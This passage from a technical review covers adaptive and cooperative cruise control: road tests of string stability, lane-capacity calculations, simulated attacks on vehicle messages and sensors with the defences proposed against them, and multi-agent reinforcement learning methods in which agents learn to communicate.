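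Messages can remove this limit. A platoon can keep a fixed distance between cars and be string stable if every car receives data from the leader or from several cars ahead. Data from only the car directly ahead isn't enough, because the radio still adds a short delay that each follower has to compensate for.

### ACC on the road

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the runs, one ACC car followed a lead car whose driver changed speed in set steps and dips. The researchers fitted their equation to the recorded speeds and checked each fitted model for string stability. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

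The fitted constants give a left-hand side between 0.3 and 0.9 in the condition above, well short of the minimum of 2 needed for stability. At its shortest setting, the model labelled Vehicle A had a time gap of about 0.8 seconds. With the same k₁ and k₂ and perfect sensors, it would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to be string stable.

They then put seven identical Vehicle A cars behind a computer-controlled leader, all at the shortest setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver took over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car. The fitted model had predicted a drop of 21 mph, so it may understate the problem.

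The platoon test included only one car model, and the conclusion about the other six depends on the fitted equation. The raw observations support that conclusion, since Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem* reports that the follower slowed more than the leader in every test. These results don't show that ACC is worse than human driving, because people also amplify disturbances, and Gunter and colleagues caution that ACC might still do better.

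Later tests gave the same result on more cars. Li and colleagues describe European experiments on more than 20 models in which every ACC system was unstable in every disturbance. Shi and Li's *Empirical study on car-following characteristics of commercial automated vehicles* found that a three-car platoon was less stable at shorter gap settings.

The finding that commercial ACC is not string stable still appears in the literature of 2025 and 2026. Korbmacher and colleagues reach this conclusion and blame manufacturers' preference for smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the cars respond slowly. Shang and Wang repeat the finding in August 2026. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) still represents commercial ACC with settings that Gunter and colleagues fitted to field data. These works rest largely on cars built before 2020, so they confirm how researchers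 see ACC more than they retest it. Some newer road data also supports the finding. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports that current ACC cars may fail even a simpler stability requirement than string stability.

The instability comes from these products, though, not from observation itself. A car without a radio can meet the condition with a long enough gap and a quick enough response. It can also track more than the car directly in front. In a simulation in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022), radar that tracked two cars ahead was enough for string stability in a wide range of conditions. In road tests, *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024) found a production car that reacts to the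 second car ahead. Its string stability improved by only about 10 per cent, but its shortest time to collision doubled.

### CACC on the road

Milanés and colleagues installed their CACC controller in four Infiniti M56 cars that came with lidar-based ACC. The factory ACC offered gaps of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds, while the CACC offered 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. They based the 0.6-second gap on estimates of what a driver needs to avoid a crash in an emergency and on earlier tests of what drivers would accept.

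The four cars drove on a public highway among other traffic. The leader moved between 25.5 and 29.5 m/s in four cycles, accelerating and braking harder each time. The other three followed it once with ACC and once with CACC, with each system set to its shortest gap.

With ACC, the third and fourth cars overshot the leader's speed, and the last car responded up to about 15 seconds late. When the leader braked at 0.1 g, the last car kept accelerating at first and then braked at 0.3 g. With CACC, the overshoot disappeared and the last car braked more gently than the leader, even though the time gap between cars was little more than half as long.

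The difference is large, but the radio may not account for all of it. The ACC was the factory program, not the CACC program with its messages switched off, so the two also differed in design and tuning. The CACC ran in the cars' sport mode, which brakes more strongly, while the ACC ran in other modes. Nissan, which makes Infiniti cars, funded the work, and two of its employees were co-authors. Radio conditions were also close to ideal, with hardly any messages lost.

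Milanés and colleagues also tested an ordinary car cutting in. In a two-car run with the gap set to 1.1 seconds, a third car moved in between and left the follower a gap of 0.42 seconds. The follower's lidar detected the third car, and the CACC braked until it had restored the 1.1-second gap. The radio could not have helped, because the third car sent no messages.

More recent tests have used shorter gaps. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.3 seconds as the shortest time gap that earlier experiments had reached with a mix of vehicles, and 0.25 seconds with identical ones. The paper's own test cars keep a fixed distance of less than 3 metres as they pull away from a traffic light, with an error of under 20 centimetres during the start. Each car uses messages only from the car directly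 ahead, so the platoon isn't string stable, and the researchers keep it short for this reason. Each car adds one to a count it receives from the car ahead, and a car whose count passes a limit switches to a time gap and starts a new platoon.

They chose this arrangement partly because a follower can check the sender with its own camera and radar. These sensors can detect the car directly ahead, but seldom the leader of a long platoon. The leader's data is therefore the hardest for a follower to verify, though it can make a platoon with fixed distances between cars string stable.

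### From gaps to lane capacity

Each car in a steady line occupies the road for its time gap plus the time its own length takes to pass. The number of cars per hour in one lane is therefore

3600 / (gap + length/speed)

A 5-metre car at 30 m/s takes 0.167 seconds to pass a fixed point. With the shortest ACC gap of 1.1 seconds, one car passes every 1.267 seconds, so a lane carries 2,842 cars an hour. With the CACC gap of 0.6 seconds, one car passes every 0.767 seconds, so the lane carries 4,696 cars an hour, or 65 per cent more.

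Both numbers are upper limits that assume an endless line of cars, all using the shortest gap and never changing lane or speed. They also overstate the need for radio in steady traffic. Li and colleagues found that some ACC cars at their shortest setting could reach a flow of more than 3,500 vehicles an hour without radio, as long as speeds stayed constant. Radio keeps short gaps usable when speeds change.

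The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Microscopic Simulation and Field Tests on I-95 Express Lanes in Northern Virginia* gives a smaller gain. In a computer simulation of a single lane with an entrance ramp, capacity rose 54 per cent, from a baseline of 2,073 vehicles per hour per lane to 3,190 with all vehicles equipped. The baseline was ordinary traffic, not traffic using adaptive cruise control (ACC).

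The equipped vehicles also used speed harmonization, in which a server slows traffic before it reaches a bottleneck, and cooperative merging, in which a roadside radio unit times the joining car to meet the end of a platoon. The 54 per cent gain comes from CACC and these two features together. Ma, Leslie and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of a Freeway Bundled Connected Automated Vehicle Application*, cite earlier simulations that help separate their effects. In those simulations, CACC raised capacity from about 2,200 to almost 4,000 when every car had it, while ACC had little effect even when most cars had it. The shorter gap is therefore probably the main source of the gain.

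The field test used five cars, four in a platoon and one joining from the ramp. Ma and colleagues measured an average of 0.84 seconds from one car to the next, which includes a gap of about 0.6 seconds. They projected a capacity by assuming ten-car platoons with 1.5 seconds between platoons:

10 × 3600 / (9 × 0.84 + 1.5) = 3,973

If one car in each platoon has just merged and also needs 1.5 seconds, the result falls to 3,703. The department's field figure of more than 3,600 is likewise an hourly flow calculated from the spacing of one platoon, not a count of thousands of cars passing a point.

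| Case | Vehicles per hour per lane | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ACC, 1.1-second gap | 2,842 | Formula, endless line |
| CACC, 0.6-second gap | 4,696 | Formula, endless line |
| Ordinary traffic | 2,073 | Simulation, U.S. Department of Transportation |
| CACC, speed harmonization and merging | 3,190 | Simulation, all vehicles equipped |
| Ten-car CACC platoons | 3,973 | Projection from five cars, Ma and colleagues |
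| The same, with merging | 3,703 | Projection from five cars |

The simulated figure is lower partly because drivers choose different gaps. In a related simulation by the same team, cars used the 0.6-second setting for 57 per cent of their following time and longer settings for the rest. The average gap was 0.7 seconds and the capacity was about 3,300. Platoons also vary in length when cars arrive at random.

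### Mixed traffic and lost messages

The gain depends heavily on how many cars have radios, because a CACC car receives no messages from an unequipped car ahead. If a share p of cars is equipped and they are randomly mixed into traffic, only a share p² of all cars are equipped and also follow an equipped car. If those cars use a 0.6-second gap and all others use 1.1 seconds, equipping 20 per cent of cars lets only 4 per cent follow closely and raises capacity by less than 2 per cent. Capacity rises by 11 per cent when half the cars are equipped and by 65 per cent when all are. A reserved lane would help by bringing the equipped cars together. Few cars on the road have suitable radios so far, so the results for low shares are the relevant ones.

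The tests also took place in favourable conditions. The platoons had four or five cars, and the drivers were taking part in an experiment. Ma and colleagues ran their tests mostly late at night with the road closed to other traffic, and based their platoon formation results on four runs with relatively reliable data. The cars took an average of 64 seconds to form a stable platoon, which is a long time on a road where other drivers keep cutting in.

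A short gap becomes risky if the messages stop. Ma and colleagues kept a radar-based ACC running in the background in case platooning failed, but warn that it may respond too slowly to be a perfect backup. At 30 m/s, a car that loses its messages at a 0.6-second gap is 18 metres from the next car, 15 metres closer than the shortest factory setting allows. It has to drop back those 15 metres using the sensors whose delay made the longer gap necessary.

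Nobody jammed the radio or sent false data in these tests, though researchers have simulated such attacks on CACC. The tests therefore help estimate M and O in the break-even formula, but not F, the value of false messages, which for a platoon has to include the harm from a crash.

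## Simulated attacks on vehicles' messages and sensors

A platoon of cars that relies on radio messages to keep short gaps can crash if those messages stop arriving or are false, so researchers test such attacks in simulation. In *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017) simulated eight cars, with an insider attacker among the followers and a leader that sped up and slowed down in a five-second cycle.

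The simulations compared three control programs that use different data. The constant-spacing controller keeps a fixed distance, set between 5 and 20 metres. It combines its own distance reading with the reported speed and acceleration of the car ahead and of the leader. The Ploeg controller keeps a gap measured in time and estimates the acceleration of the car ahead when no report arrives. The consensus controller keeps longer gaps and uses the reported position, speed and acceleration of every car in the platoon.

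To simulate the worst case of jamming, the researchers made the cars discard every message from a chosen moment on. In the other attacks, the insider falsified only one value in its own messages.

| Attack | Constant spacing | Ploeg | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Crashes | Some crashes | Crashes if jamming starts late in the leader's acceleration |
| False position | No crash | No crash | Crashes |
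| False speed | Crashes | No crash | No crash |
| False acceleration | Crashes | Crashes | No crash |

The controllers are vulnerable to false values in the data they use directly, so the choice of controller affects which false values can cause a crash. Only the consensus controller uses reported positions, and only its cars crashed when the insider's reported position drifted away from its real one. They collided at 2 to 9 m/s. The consensus controller tolerated false accelerations, probably because each car takes the whole platoon into account.

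The insider reported accelerations of up to 30 m/s², about three times what an ordinary car can manage, so a simple plausibility check would reject them. Van der Heijden and colleagues used these extreme values to find the greatest possible damage, and they expect that an insider who falsifies several values consistently would be harder to detect.

### Gaps that only messages make safe

An attacker needs no credentials to jam messages, and jamming did the most harm to the controller that kept the shortest gaps between vehicles. Each five-second cycle had a window of at least two seconds when starting to jam would cause a collision in the constant-spacing platoon.

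At 100 km/h, a car covers a 5-metre gap in 0.18 seconds, whereas the shortest factory ACC gap in the Infiniti road tests was 1.1 seconds. If messages stop while two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with 5 metres between them, the follower must rely on its own sensors to detect braking. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower takes half a second to detect this and respond, the gap shrinks to 4 metres and the follower is travelling 4 m/s faster than the car ahead. Both cars now brake equally hard, so the difference in speed remains and they collide one second later.

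The follower can't widen the gap immediately when it notices that messages have stopped. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the car ahead, it needs 14 seconds to drop back from 5 metres to 33. During that time it is worse off than a car that never had a radio, so F is below O in the break-even formula even though the attacker has sent no false messages.

The Ploeg controller bridges short interruptions by estimating the missing value, but the estimate gets worse the longer the interruption lasts. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore suggest that a car should estimate first and then switch to plain ACC. They add that the whole platoon has to agree on the switch, because otherwise its cars would follow different rules.

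Partial jamming is less damaging. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Alipour-Fanid and colleagues in which a drone above the platoon blocked some of the messages. The platoon stayed string stable at a time gap of 1.7 seconds, while the same cars using ACC needed 2.2 seconds. Intermittent messages can still help if the gap is long enough for the cars to cope when messages are lost.

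Designers can also reduce the exposure by how they write the control program. In *Impact Sensitivity Analysis of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Against Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2023) wrote one CACC controller in two mathematically equivalent ways. One version reads two values from the radio, the acceleration of the car ahead and the acceleration that car's controller has requested. The other reads only the car's acceleration. Both versions drive identically when the data is accurate, but a false requested acceleration can't affect the second.

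Huisman and colleagues measure the exposure by estimating the reachable set, which contains every combination of gap error and speed difference that an attacker can produce with false data of limited size. The set can differ considerably between the two versions. However, false readings of distance and relative speed from the car's own sensors enter both versions in the same way, so choosing one version over the other doesn't protect against them.

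### How one false report spreads through traffic

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated a road network with 1,870 vehicles. One vehicle in five was an attacker, and 150 of the others changed speed in response to messages. Vehicles collided 66 times in the run without attacks and 105 times when the attackers sent false speeds and related motion data.

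In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind it accelerated from near standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s.

The increase from 66 to 105 collisions is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 17 of the 105 collisions involved a car that was acting on an attacked message at the time. The other eight groups of attacks changed the total by −6 to +10, and every run used the same traffic and random seeds, so it is impossible to tell how much of these changes is due to chance. The simulation also switched off the normal safe-speed check while a car followed a message. The results therefore apply to cars that act on messages without checking them against their own sensors, and a working radar would have detected the stationary car.

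In the same simulation, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and a car that Gaber and colleagues label A started to move in response. A then broadcast its real movement, which caused another car, B, to accelerate from rest. B had acted on a true report from an honest sender, so no check on that message could have revealed the attack.

### One false vehicle at a traffic light

An attacker who deceives roadside equipment can affect more vehicles than one who deceives a platoon. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined I-SIG, a traffic signal system sponsored by the U.S. Department of Transportation. Cars broadcast their position and speed, and a roadside computer estimates when each will reach the stop line, then chooses the green times that minimise total delay. I-SIG's developers had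 tested it at real junctions in Arizona and California, where it reduced total delay by 26.6 per cent.

The attacker in this study has one car, which may be parked at a nearby petrol station. The car uses its own valid certificate and falsifies only its position and speed. In simulation, it increased total delay by an average of 68.1 per cent at a junction that usually had about 100 vehicles, leaving traffic 23.4 per cent worse off than with no such system.

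A single report can do this because the planning takes a shortcut. The roadside computer has only a few seconds to finish a plan, so the developers limited it to two stages, in which each direction of traffic gets one green light. The plan must serve every expected vehicle during that green light, including a false one that appears to arrive very late, so the light stays green for a car that doesn't exist while real cars wait. With four or more stages, the program can leave the late vehicle for a second green light.

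These numbers give a break-even attack rate. Let the delay without the system be 100. With honest messages it is 73.4, and with the false vehicle it is 73.4 × 1.681, or 123.4. Delay is a cost, so the signs in the formula reverse:

q* = (100 − 73.4) / (123.4 − 73.4) = 0.53

The connected signal would lose its advantage if the attacker were active slightly more than half of the time. This estimate is rough because the saving comes from the developers' tests and the added delay from a simulation. The 68.1 per cent added delay is also a worst case, found by trying every possible false report. Practical limits would hardly protect the junction, though, because an attacker with time to try only about four reports on a laptop still added 68.0 per cent.

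The result changes much more with the set-up. Chen and colleagues also simulated a real junction under continuous attack for an hour, varying the share of cars with radios. The last column of the table applies the same formula and assumes that the system always saves 26.6 per cent.

| Cars with radios | Planning stages | Delay added by the attack | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 66.7% | 0.54 |
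| 100% | 5 | 4.8% | None, the system stays ahead |
| 75% | 2 | 61.7% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 5 | 181.6% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2 | 64.2% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 5 | 193.3% | 0.19 |
| 25% | 2 | 46.2% | 0.78 |
| 25% | 5 | 133.2% | 0.27 |

Adding planning stages almost eliminates the problem when every car has a radio, but makes it far worse when some do not. The system estimates where the cars without radios are by finding the farthest stopped car that has reported its position and counting the lane between it and the stop line as full. One false report of a stopped car far from the junction can therefore create a whole phantom queue. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years for 95 per cent of cars to have radios, so the mixed case matters more.

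The low rates in the table are probably still too high. The formula treats each period of attack as separate, but with five stages the delays accumulated until cars waiting to turn left blocked the lanes beside them. Less than 20 minutes of attack was enough to start this. In the jam that followed, 22 per cent of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

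### Moving a car that others can see

Platoons and traffic signals exchange a few numbers about each vehicle. In collaborative perception, cars share much more by sending each other what their sensors detect. They can share raw lidar points, which takes a lot of bandwidth, or a finished list of objects, which loses detail. Most current research uses an intermediate form. Each car's neural network turns its lidar points into a feature map, a grid of numbers that encodes what the car has detected at each place. The receiver merges the maps from all the cars and looks for objects in the result.

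A sender can therefore change what the receiver detects. If it alters the numbers it sends for the area around a real vehicle, the merged map may show that vehicle somewhere else, even though the receiver's own sensors and the other senders locate it correctly.

Qingzhao Zhang and other researchers had already shown in 2024 that an insider could make objects appear or vanish in this way. They also proposed a defence in which each car maps which parts of its visible surroundings are free or occupied, and raises an alarm if the merged result disagrees with the map. An invented car in an empty lane conflicts with the map over a large area. Attackers could avoid the check by placing false objects where the victim can't see, but those places tend to be far away and seldom affect how the victim drives.

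*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this limitation. The attacker leaves the number of objects unchanged and shifts the reported position of a real, visible vehicle by at most half a metre per frame (one round of sensing, with ten to twenty rounds a second). The victim's tracking software combines the false positions into a path, and its prediction software extends that path. A shift of 0.5 metres per frame produces a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which becomes a prediction error of 3 to 5 metres, enough to make a car that is staying in its lane seem about to cut in.

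Zhang and colleagues tested the two steps separately. For single frames, they tried to shift a vehicle's detected position by 0.5 to 2 metres and counted the attack as successful if the detected position overlapped sufficiently with the false one. The attack succeeded in 75 to 94 per cent of cases on simulated data, depending on the perception model, and in 76 per cent on recordings from real vehicles. The attacker normally needs to know the victim's perception model, which is easy if both cars run the same one. When the victim used a different kind of model, the attack still succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases.

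For sequences of frames, the victim sometimes predicted that the other vehicle would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19 to 50 per cent of simulated scenes, but in only 7 to 11 per cent of the 45 scenes from real recordings. The paper's headline figure of up to 50 per cent comes from the simulated scenes, and the range from real recordings is probably the better guide to real roads.

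The recordings can't show how the victim would react, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a driving simulation. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked on a clear road and lost on average about half its speed within one second. In another ten runs, the attacker moved a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane instead of moving one in. The victim braked late in four of them, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case it was 0.1 seconds, too short to stop. The simulation had few runs and used low speeds of around 22 km/h.

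Stronger authentication would not stop this attack, because the attacker has valid credentials, takes part under its own identity, and changes only its own data before sending it.

### Deceiving a car that only watches

A car without a radio is immune to all of these messages, but an attacker can falsify what it senses. Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, modelled false sensor readings in ACC cars. In the notation of the ACC equation used for the road tests, the attacker multiplies the measured distance by 1 + α and the measured difference in speed by 1 + β:

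acceleration = k₁((1 + α)d − d₀ − hv) + k₂(1 + β)(u − v)

A positive α makes the car ahead seem farther away than it is. Ignoring the small standstill distance d₀, an ACC car that normally stays 33 metres behind at 30 m/s will settle at 22 metres if its readings are 50 per cent too long. It measures that gap as 33 metres, so nothing in its own data looks wrong, but the time gap has fallen from 1.1 seconds to 0.73.

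False readings also affect string stability. Wang and colleagues' stability analysis leads to this condition:

k₁h² + 2k₂h(1 + β) ≥ 2(1 + α)

With α and β at zero, this is the condition that commercial ACC cars already failed on the road. Overstating the distance raises the right side, and understating the speed difference lowers the left side. Wang and colleagues used values that make the left side 0.81 and the right side 2 without any attack. At the extremes of their tests, with α at 0.8 and β at −0.7, the left side falls to 0.46 and the right side rises to 3.6.

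Wang and colleagues then simulated 40 cars on a ring road. Eight had ACC, and the attacker controlled the readings of four. Overstated distances produced stronger waves of braking and smaller gaps, but also let more cars through per hour. Understated distances made the traffic calmer and reduced its flow. Rear-end collisions occurred in a separate test where the attacker altered the cars' acceleration commands, but the researchers do not report a collision risk for false readings alone. Their model leaves out sensor delay, which would worsen the effects.

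The model applies whether the attacker inserts the false reading through the car's internal network, possibly remotely with malware, or misleads the sensor from outside. Van der Heijden and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers had already tricked lidar and cameras in the laboratory. They added that attacks from outside need a line of sight and extra equipment, so malware alone can't carry them out.

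The remaining method is to drive badly on purpose. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe work by Gerdes and colleagues, in which one car in an ACC platoon varied its motion to make its neighbours use much more energy. In related work by Dadras and colleagues, the attacker made the platoon unstable, so that it would eventually break up. In these attacks, the sensor readings are accurate and the following cars respond as designed.

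Such an attacker relies mostly on string instability to amplify small changes in speed. With the values that Wang and colleagues use, a slow wave in speed with a period of about 37 seconds grows by 21 per cent at each ACC car. If the attacker varies its speed by 1 m/s either way, which looks like slightly careless driving from directly behind, the speed of the tenth car behind it varies by almost 7 m/s.

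An attacker can also mislead prediction software by driving, as in the attack described earlier, in which small movements suggested a lane change that never happened. Zhang and colleagues produce the same false prediction by radio, using the position of an innocent third car. Their attacker doesn't have to drive beside the victim or be near the collision.

### What each attack requires

The table compares the attacks by what they demand of the attacker and by how many vehicles they deceive directly.

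| Attack | Equipment | Distance | Physical risk to the attacker | Vehicles deceived directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False message from an insider | One vehicle's radio and valid credentials | Radio range, about 300 metres in the traffic signal study | Little or none | Potentially every receiver in range |
| Jamming | A transmitter, no credentials | Radio range | Little or none | Every receiver in range loses messages |
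| False reading inserted inside the car | Access to that car's internal network | Any, if malware gives access | Little or none | One |
| Sensor spoofing from outside | A device aimed at the sensor | Line of sight | Some, if close to moving traffic | Usually one |
| Misleading driving | A vehicle | Close enough for the victim to react | The attacker may be in the crash | Those that can see it |

Messages give an attacker greater reach at less personal risk, especially when the receiver is infrastructure. Chen and colleagues point out that an attack on messages between vehicles affects at most one lane at a time, while an attack on a traffic signal affects every vehicle at the junction. The main obstacle is getting valid credentials, but anyone who buys a car with a radio has a set and can take their time tampering with the car.

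The last column understates the damage from attacks on observation, because the effects can spread beyond the vehicles that were deceived. A wave of braking passes from car to car without any radio, and a driver needs neither credentials nor technical knowledge to start one. But the wave moves along one road and the attacker must stay there to keep it going, whereas a false message can reach several roads at once.

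### Checking messages against sensors

The usual defence against insiders is misbehaviour detection that compares messages with the receiving car's own sensor readings. It works best for the car directly ahead, which radar measures continuously.

Boddupalli, Rao and Ray (2021), in *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, built such a check for a CACC controller with a time gap of 0.55 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the corresponding ACC. The controller receives only one value by radio, the acceleration of the car ahead. A neural network learns how the following car normally responds in each situation, and the system raises an alarm when the actual response differs by more than a threshold. It then discards the message and estimates the acceleration of the car ahead from changes in that car's measured speed. Before applying the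 result, it checks that the gap would be safe even if the car ahead stopped suddenly. If not, it falls back to ACC.

When the attacker added a constant error of only 0.1 m/s² to the reported acceleration, the car without this protection spent 63 per cent of the time closer than its minimum gap of 0.55 seconds. The protected car's gap stayed between 0.55 and 0.75 seconds, so it kept most of the benefit of CACC.

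However, the system raises many false alarms. In a test where about a quarter of the messages were false, only 25 to 35 per cent of alarms were correct at the settings that caught nearly all the false messages. Flagging every message would have been correct about 25 per cent of the time. This is tolerable only because the car usually continues at almost the same gap after an alarm. The detector would not suit a system that responded to each alarm by braking or leaving the platoon.

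The check also has less independent data to use when the message concerns something other than the car ahead, such as the leader of a long platoon. I-SIG has no independent data on the attacking vehicle, only that vehicle's own messages. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the messages with data from the detectors that many cities have buried at stop lines, or from cameras. An attacker would then need a real car on the detector to support the false report.

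Collaborative perception is harder to check because small errors fall within the normal disagreement between sensors. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated data, the free-space check from 2024 caught 47 to 73 per cent of shifts between 0.5 and 2 metres, but only 5 to 13 per cent in scenes where each shift was at most 0.5 metres. Two other defences, which compare entire feature maps, caught 4 to 8 per cent of attacks in those scenes. All three defences were set to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of honest cases, so random guessing at that rate would also have caught 5 per cent of attacks. Comparing whole maps fails because the attack changes less than 0.04 per cent of the map, so averaging hides the change.

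Zhang and colleagues' own defence checks only objects that could affect the victim car's driving. If the merged position of such an object differs from what the car's own sensors detect, the defence compares the feature maps in the small area around the object. The defence caught 58 to 84 per cent of attacks in simulated scenes and about half in scenes from real recordings, at the same rate of false alarms.

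This defence best detects the unusually strong signal an attacker uses to outweigh the honest cars, so an attacker who knows about it can adapt. When the attacker did not amplify the signal, the defence caught only 9 to 15 per cent of single-frame attacks, and the attacks still succeeded in 42 to 68 per cent of cases. The defence makes the attack less reliable, but Zhang and colleagues say it does not guarantee protection.

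A car could avoid the problem by ignoring shared data about anything its own sensors detect well, and it would lose little because messages add little there. But it would still have to rely on others for the areas it can't see, which are the reason for sharing data. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in hidden areas are usually too far away to be dangerous. That may be true on an open road, but a car pulling out past a parked lorry needs accurate data about a hidden area close by.

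*GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that saving bandwidth makes hidden areas more attractive to attackers. In the system studied, a car requests data mainly for places where its own view is uncertain, and senders transmit only those parts of their maps. False data about these places is more likely to be sent and to influence the merged result, and the car has less other data to check it against.

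A car can also compare senders with each other and trust the majority, which helps in places it can't see but fails when several senders are malicious. He et al. found that attackers can make each other look reliable even without coordinating, because their false maps resemble one another, which makes honest cars look like the exceptions. The paper's defence combines three tests of each sender, one of which compares the sender's data with the scene structure the receiver sees. With four attackers, it kept an average precision of 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented objects, while defences based on a single test did much worse.

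All of these checks against a car's own view assume that no one has tampered with its sensors. Boddupalli and colleagues state this assumption and defend it by arguing that attacking a sensor and attacking a radio link take different methods. To defeat the check on the car ahead, an attacker would have to send a false message and produce a matching false sensor reading in the same car at the same time. That requires credentials and either a line of sight or access to the victim's internal network.

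## Trained teams with and without messages, and under attack

Engineers decide in advance what data the cars in a platoon send each other, such as speed and acceleration. A team of agents can instead learn through training what to send, or learn to coordinate without sending anything.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that it chooses well-rewarded actions more often. The policy is usually a neural network that turns observations into actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. This is harder because each agent must adapt to partners whose behaviour keeps changing as they learn.

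Most researchers therefore give the team more information during training than it will have later. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and Wittner describes it as the most common approach. In a simulator, the training program can use the whole state and every agent's observations to judge how good each action was. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations and any messages the task allows, as in the Dec-POMDP.

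### How agents learn a code

A code is hard to learn by trial and error because neither the sender nor the receiver benefits from learning it alone. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) points out that a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly. If the receiver doesn't, the sender learns to stop sending it.

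"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compares two training methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is one more action, and the agent learns from rewards which message to send. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the training program connects the sender's network directly to the receiver's. When the receiver makes an error, the program calculates how a slightly different message would have changed the error and adjusts the sender's network to reduce it. DIAL messages are real numbers with added noise during training, and after training the program converts each to 0 or 1.

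One of their tests was a prison riddle. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have been there. With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal strategy. In the code that DIAL learned, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had visited. With four, DIAL did best when all the agents shared one network. Agents that each trained their own network with RIAL did no better than agents with no channel. The switch is modeled as a one-bit message, but it is also a very small shared workspace, since all the prisoners use it.

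Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, trained larger teams with a system called CommNet. Each agent j receives the average of the other agents' internal states:

c_j = (1 / (J − 1)) × Σ h_k, summed over every agent k except j

Here J is the number of agents and h_k is a list of numbers encoding what agent k has observed. Agent j's network combines c_j with its own state, and can repeat the exchange before it chooses an action. Because averaging is simple arithmetic, the training program can trace an error back to every sender.

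In a test of CommNet, up to ten cars crossed a simulated traffic junction on a 14 by 14 grid. Each car saw only the squares next to it and either moved forward or waited. A run failed if any cars collided within 40 steps. With a network that had long-term memory, 9.4 per cent of runs failed without messages and 1.6 per cent failed with them. With a simple network without memory, the rates were 20.6 and 2.2 per cent, so memory probably provides some of the benefit of messages. Messages helped more when cars could see less, and cars that saw nothing still succeeded in 90 per cent of runs by using messages.

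"Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation" also tested teams on a task in which five agents, drawn from a pool of 500 each round, each pulled one of five levers. They earned more for pulling more different levers. Teams trained by reinforcement learning pulled an average of 94 per cent of the levers with messages and 59 per cent without. Agents choosing at random would average 67 per cent, so the teams without messages did worse than chance and were a weak comparison.

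*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) reports that later methods also learn when to send messages and to whom. Wittner notes that the learned codes are often hard for people to interpret, which makes misbehaviour harder to detect. A receiver can check whether a car could physically have reached a reported speed, but it has no similar test for a list of numbers without units.

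### Training with messages and acting without them

Agents can also use messages in training and work without them afterwards. Lee and colleagues published a method for this, called IWoL ("interaction-world latent"), in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Each agent learns to predict, from its own observation, the information that messages would have given it.

During training, each agent's network first condenses its observation into a list of numbers, f. A communication module selects which agents should exchange messages and passes messages between them for several rounds. This gives agent i a processed message, m, that summarises the messages it received. A separate encoder computes a second list, z, from f alone. One decoder then tries to reconstruct m from z, and another tries to reconstruct the privileged state, s, from z. The privileged state is information that is available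 in the simulator but that the agent will lack once deployed, such as other agents' complete internal states.

Training minimises the total

L = L_RL + 0.05 × ‖ŝ − s‖² + 0.05 × ‖m̂ − m‖²

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and the hats mark the reconstructions. After training, the agent no longer needs the communication module or the decoders. It computes z from its own observation and acts on it. Lee and colleagues also trained a messaging variant, which keeps the communication module in use and acts on m directly.

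The message-free agent can recover only the information its observation contains. A prediction that minimises squared error equals the average of the possible messages, given what the agent observes. Suppose a parked lorry hides a side road where a car is waiting half the time, and the message is 1 if the car is there and 0 if not. If nothing visible distinguishes the two cases, the best prediction is always 0.5. The agent can still learn to slow down beside parked lorries, but without knowing whether a car is behind a particular one.

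### The ten-task comparison

Lee and colleagues tested both variants on ten tasks in simulated driving, wheeled robots, four-legged robots and pairs of robotic hands. The message-free variant earned the highest reward in seven tasks and the messaging variant in the other three. In every task, the other variant came second, ahead of all four earlier methods.

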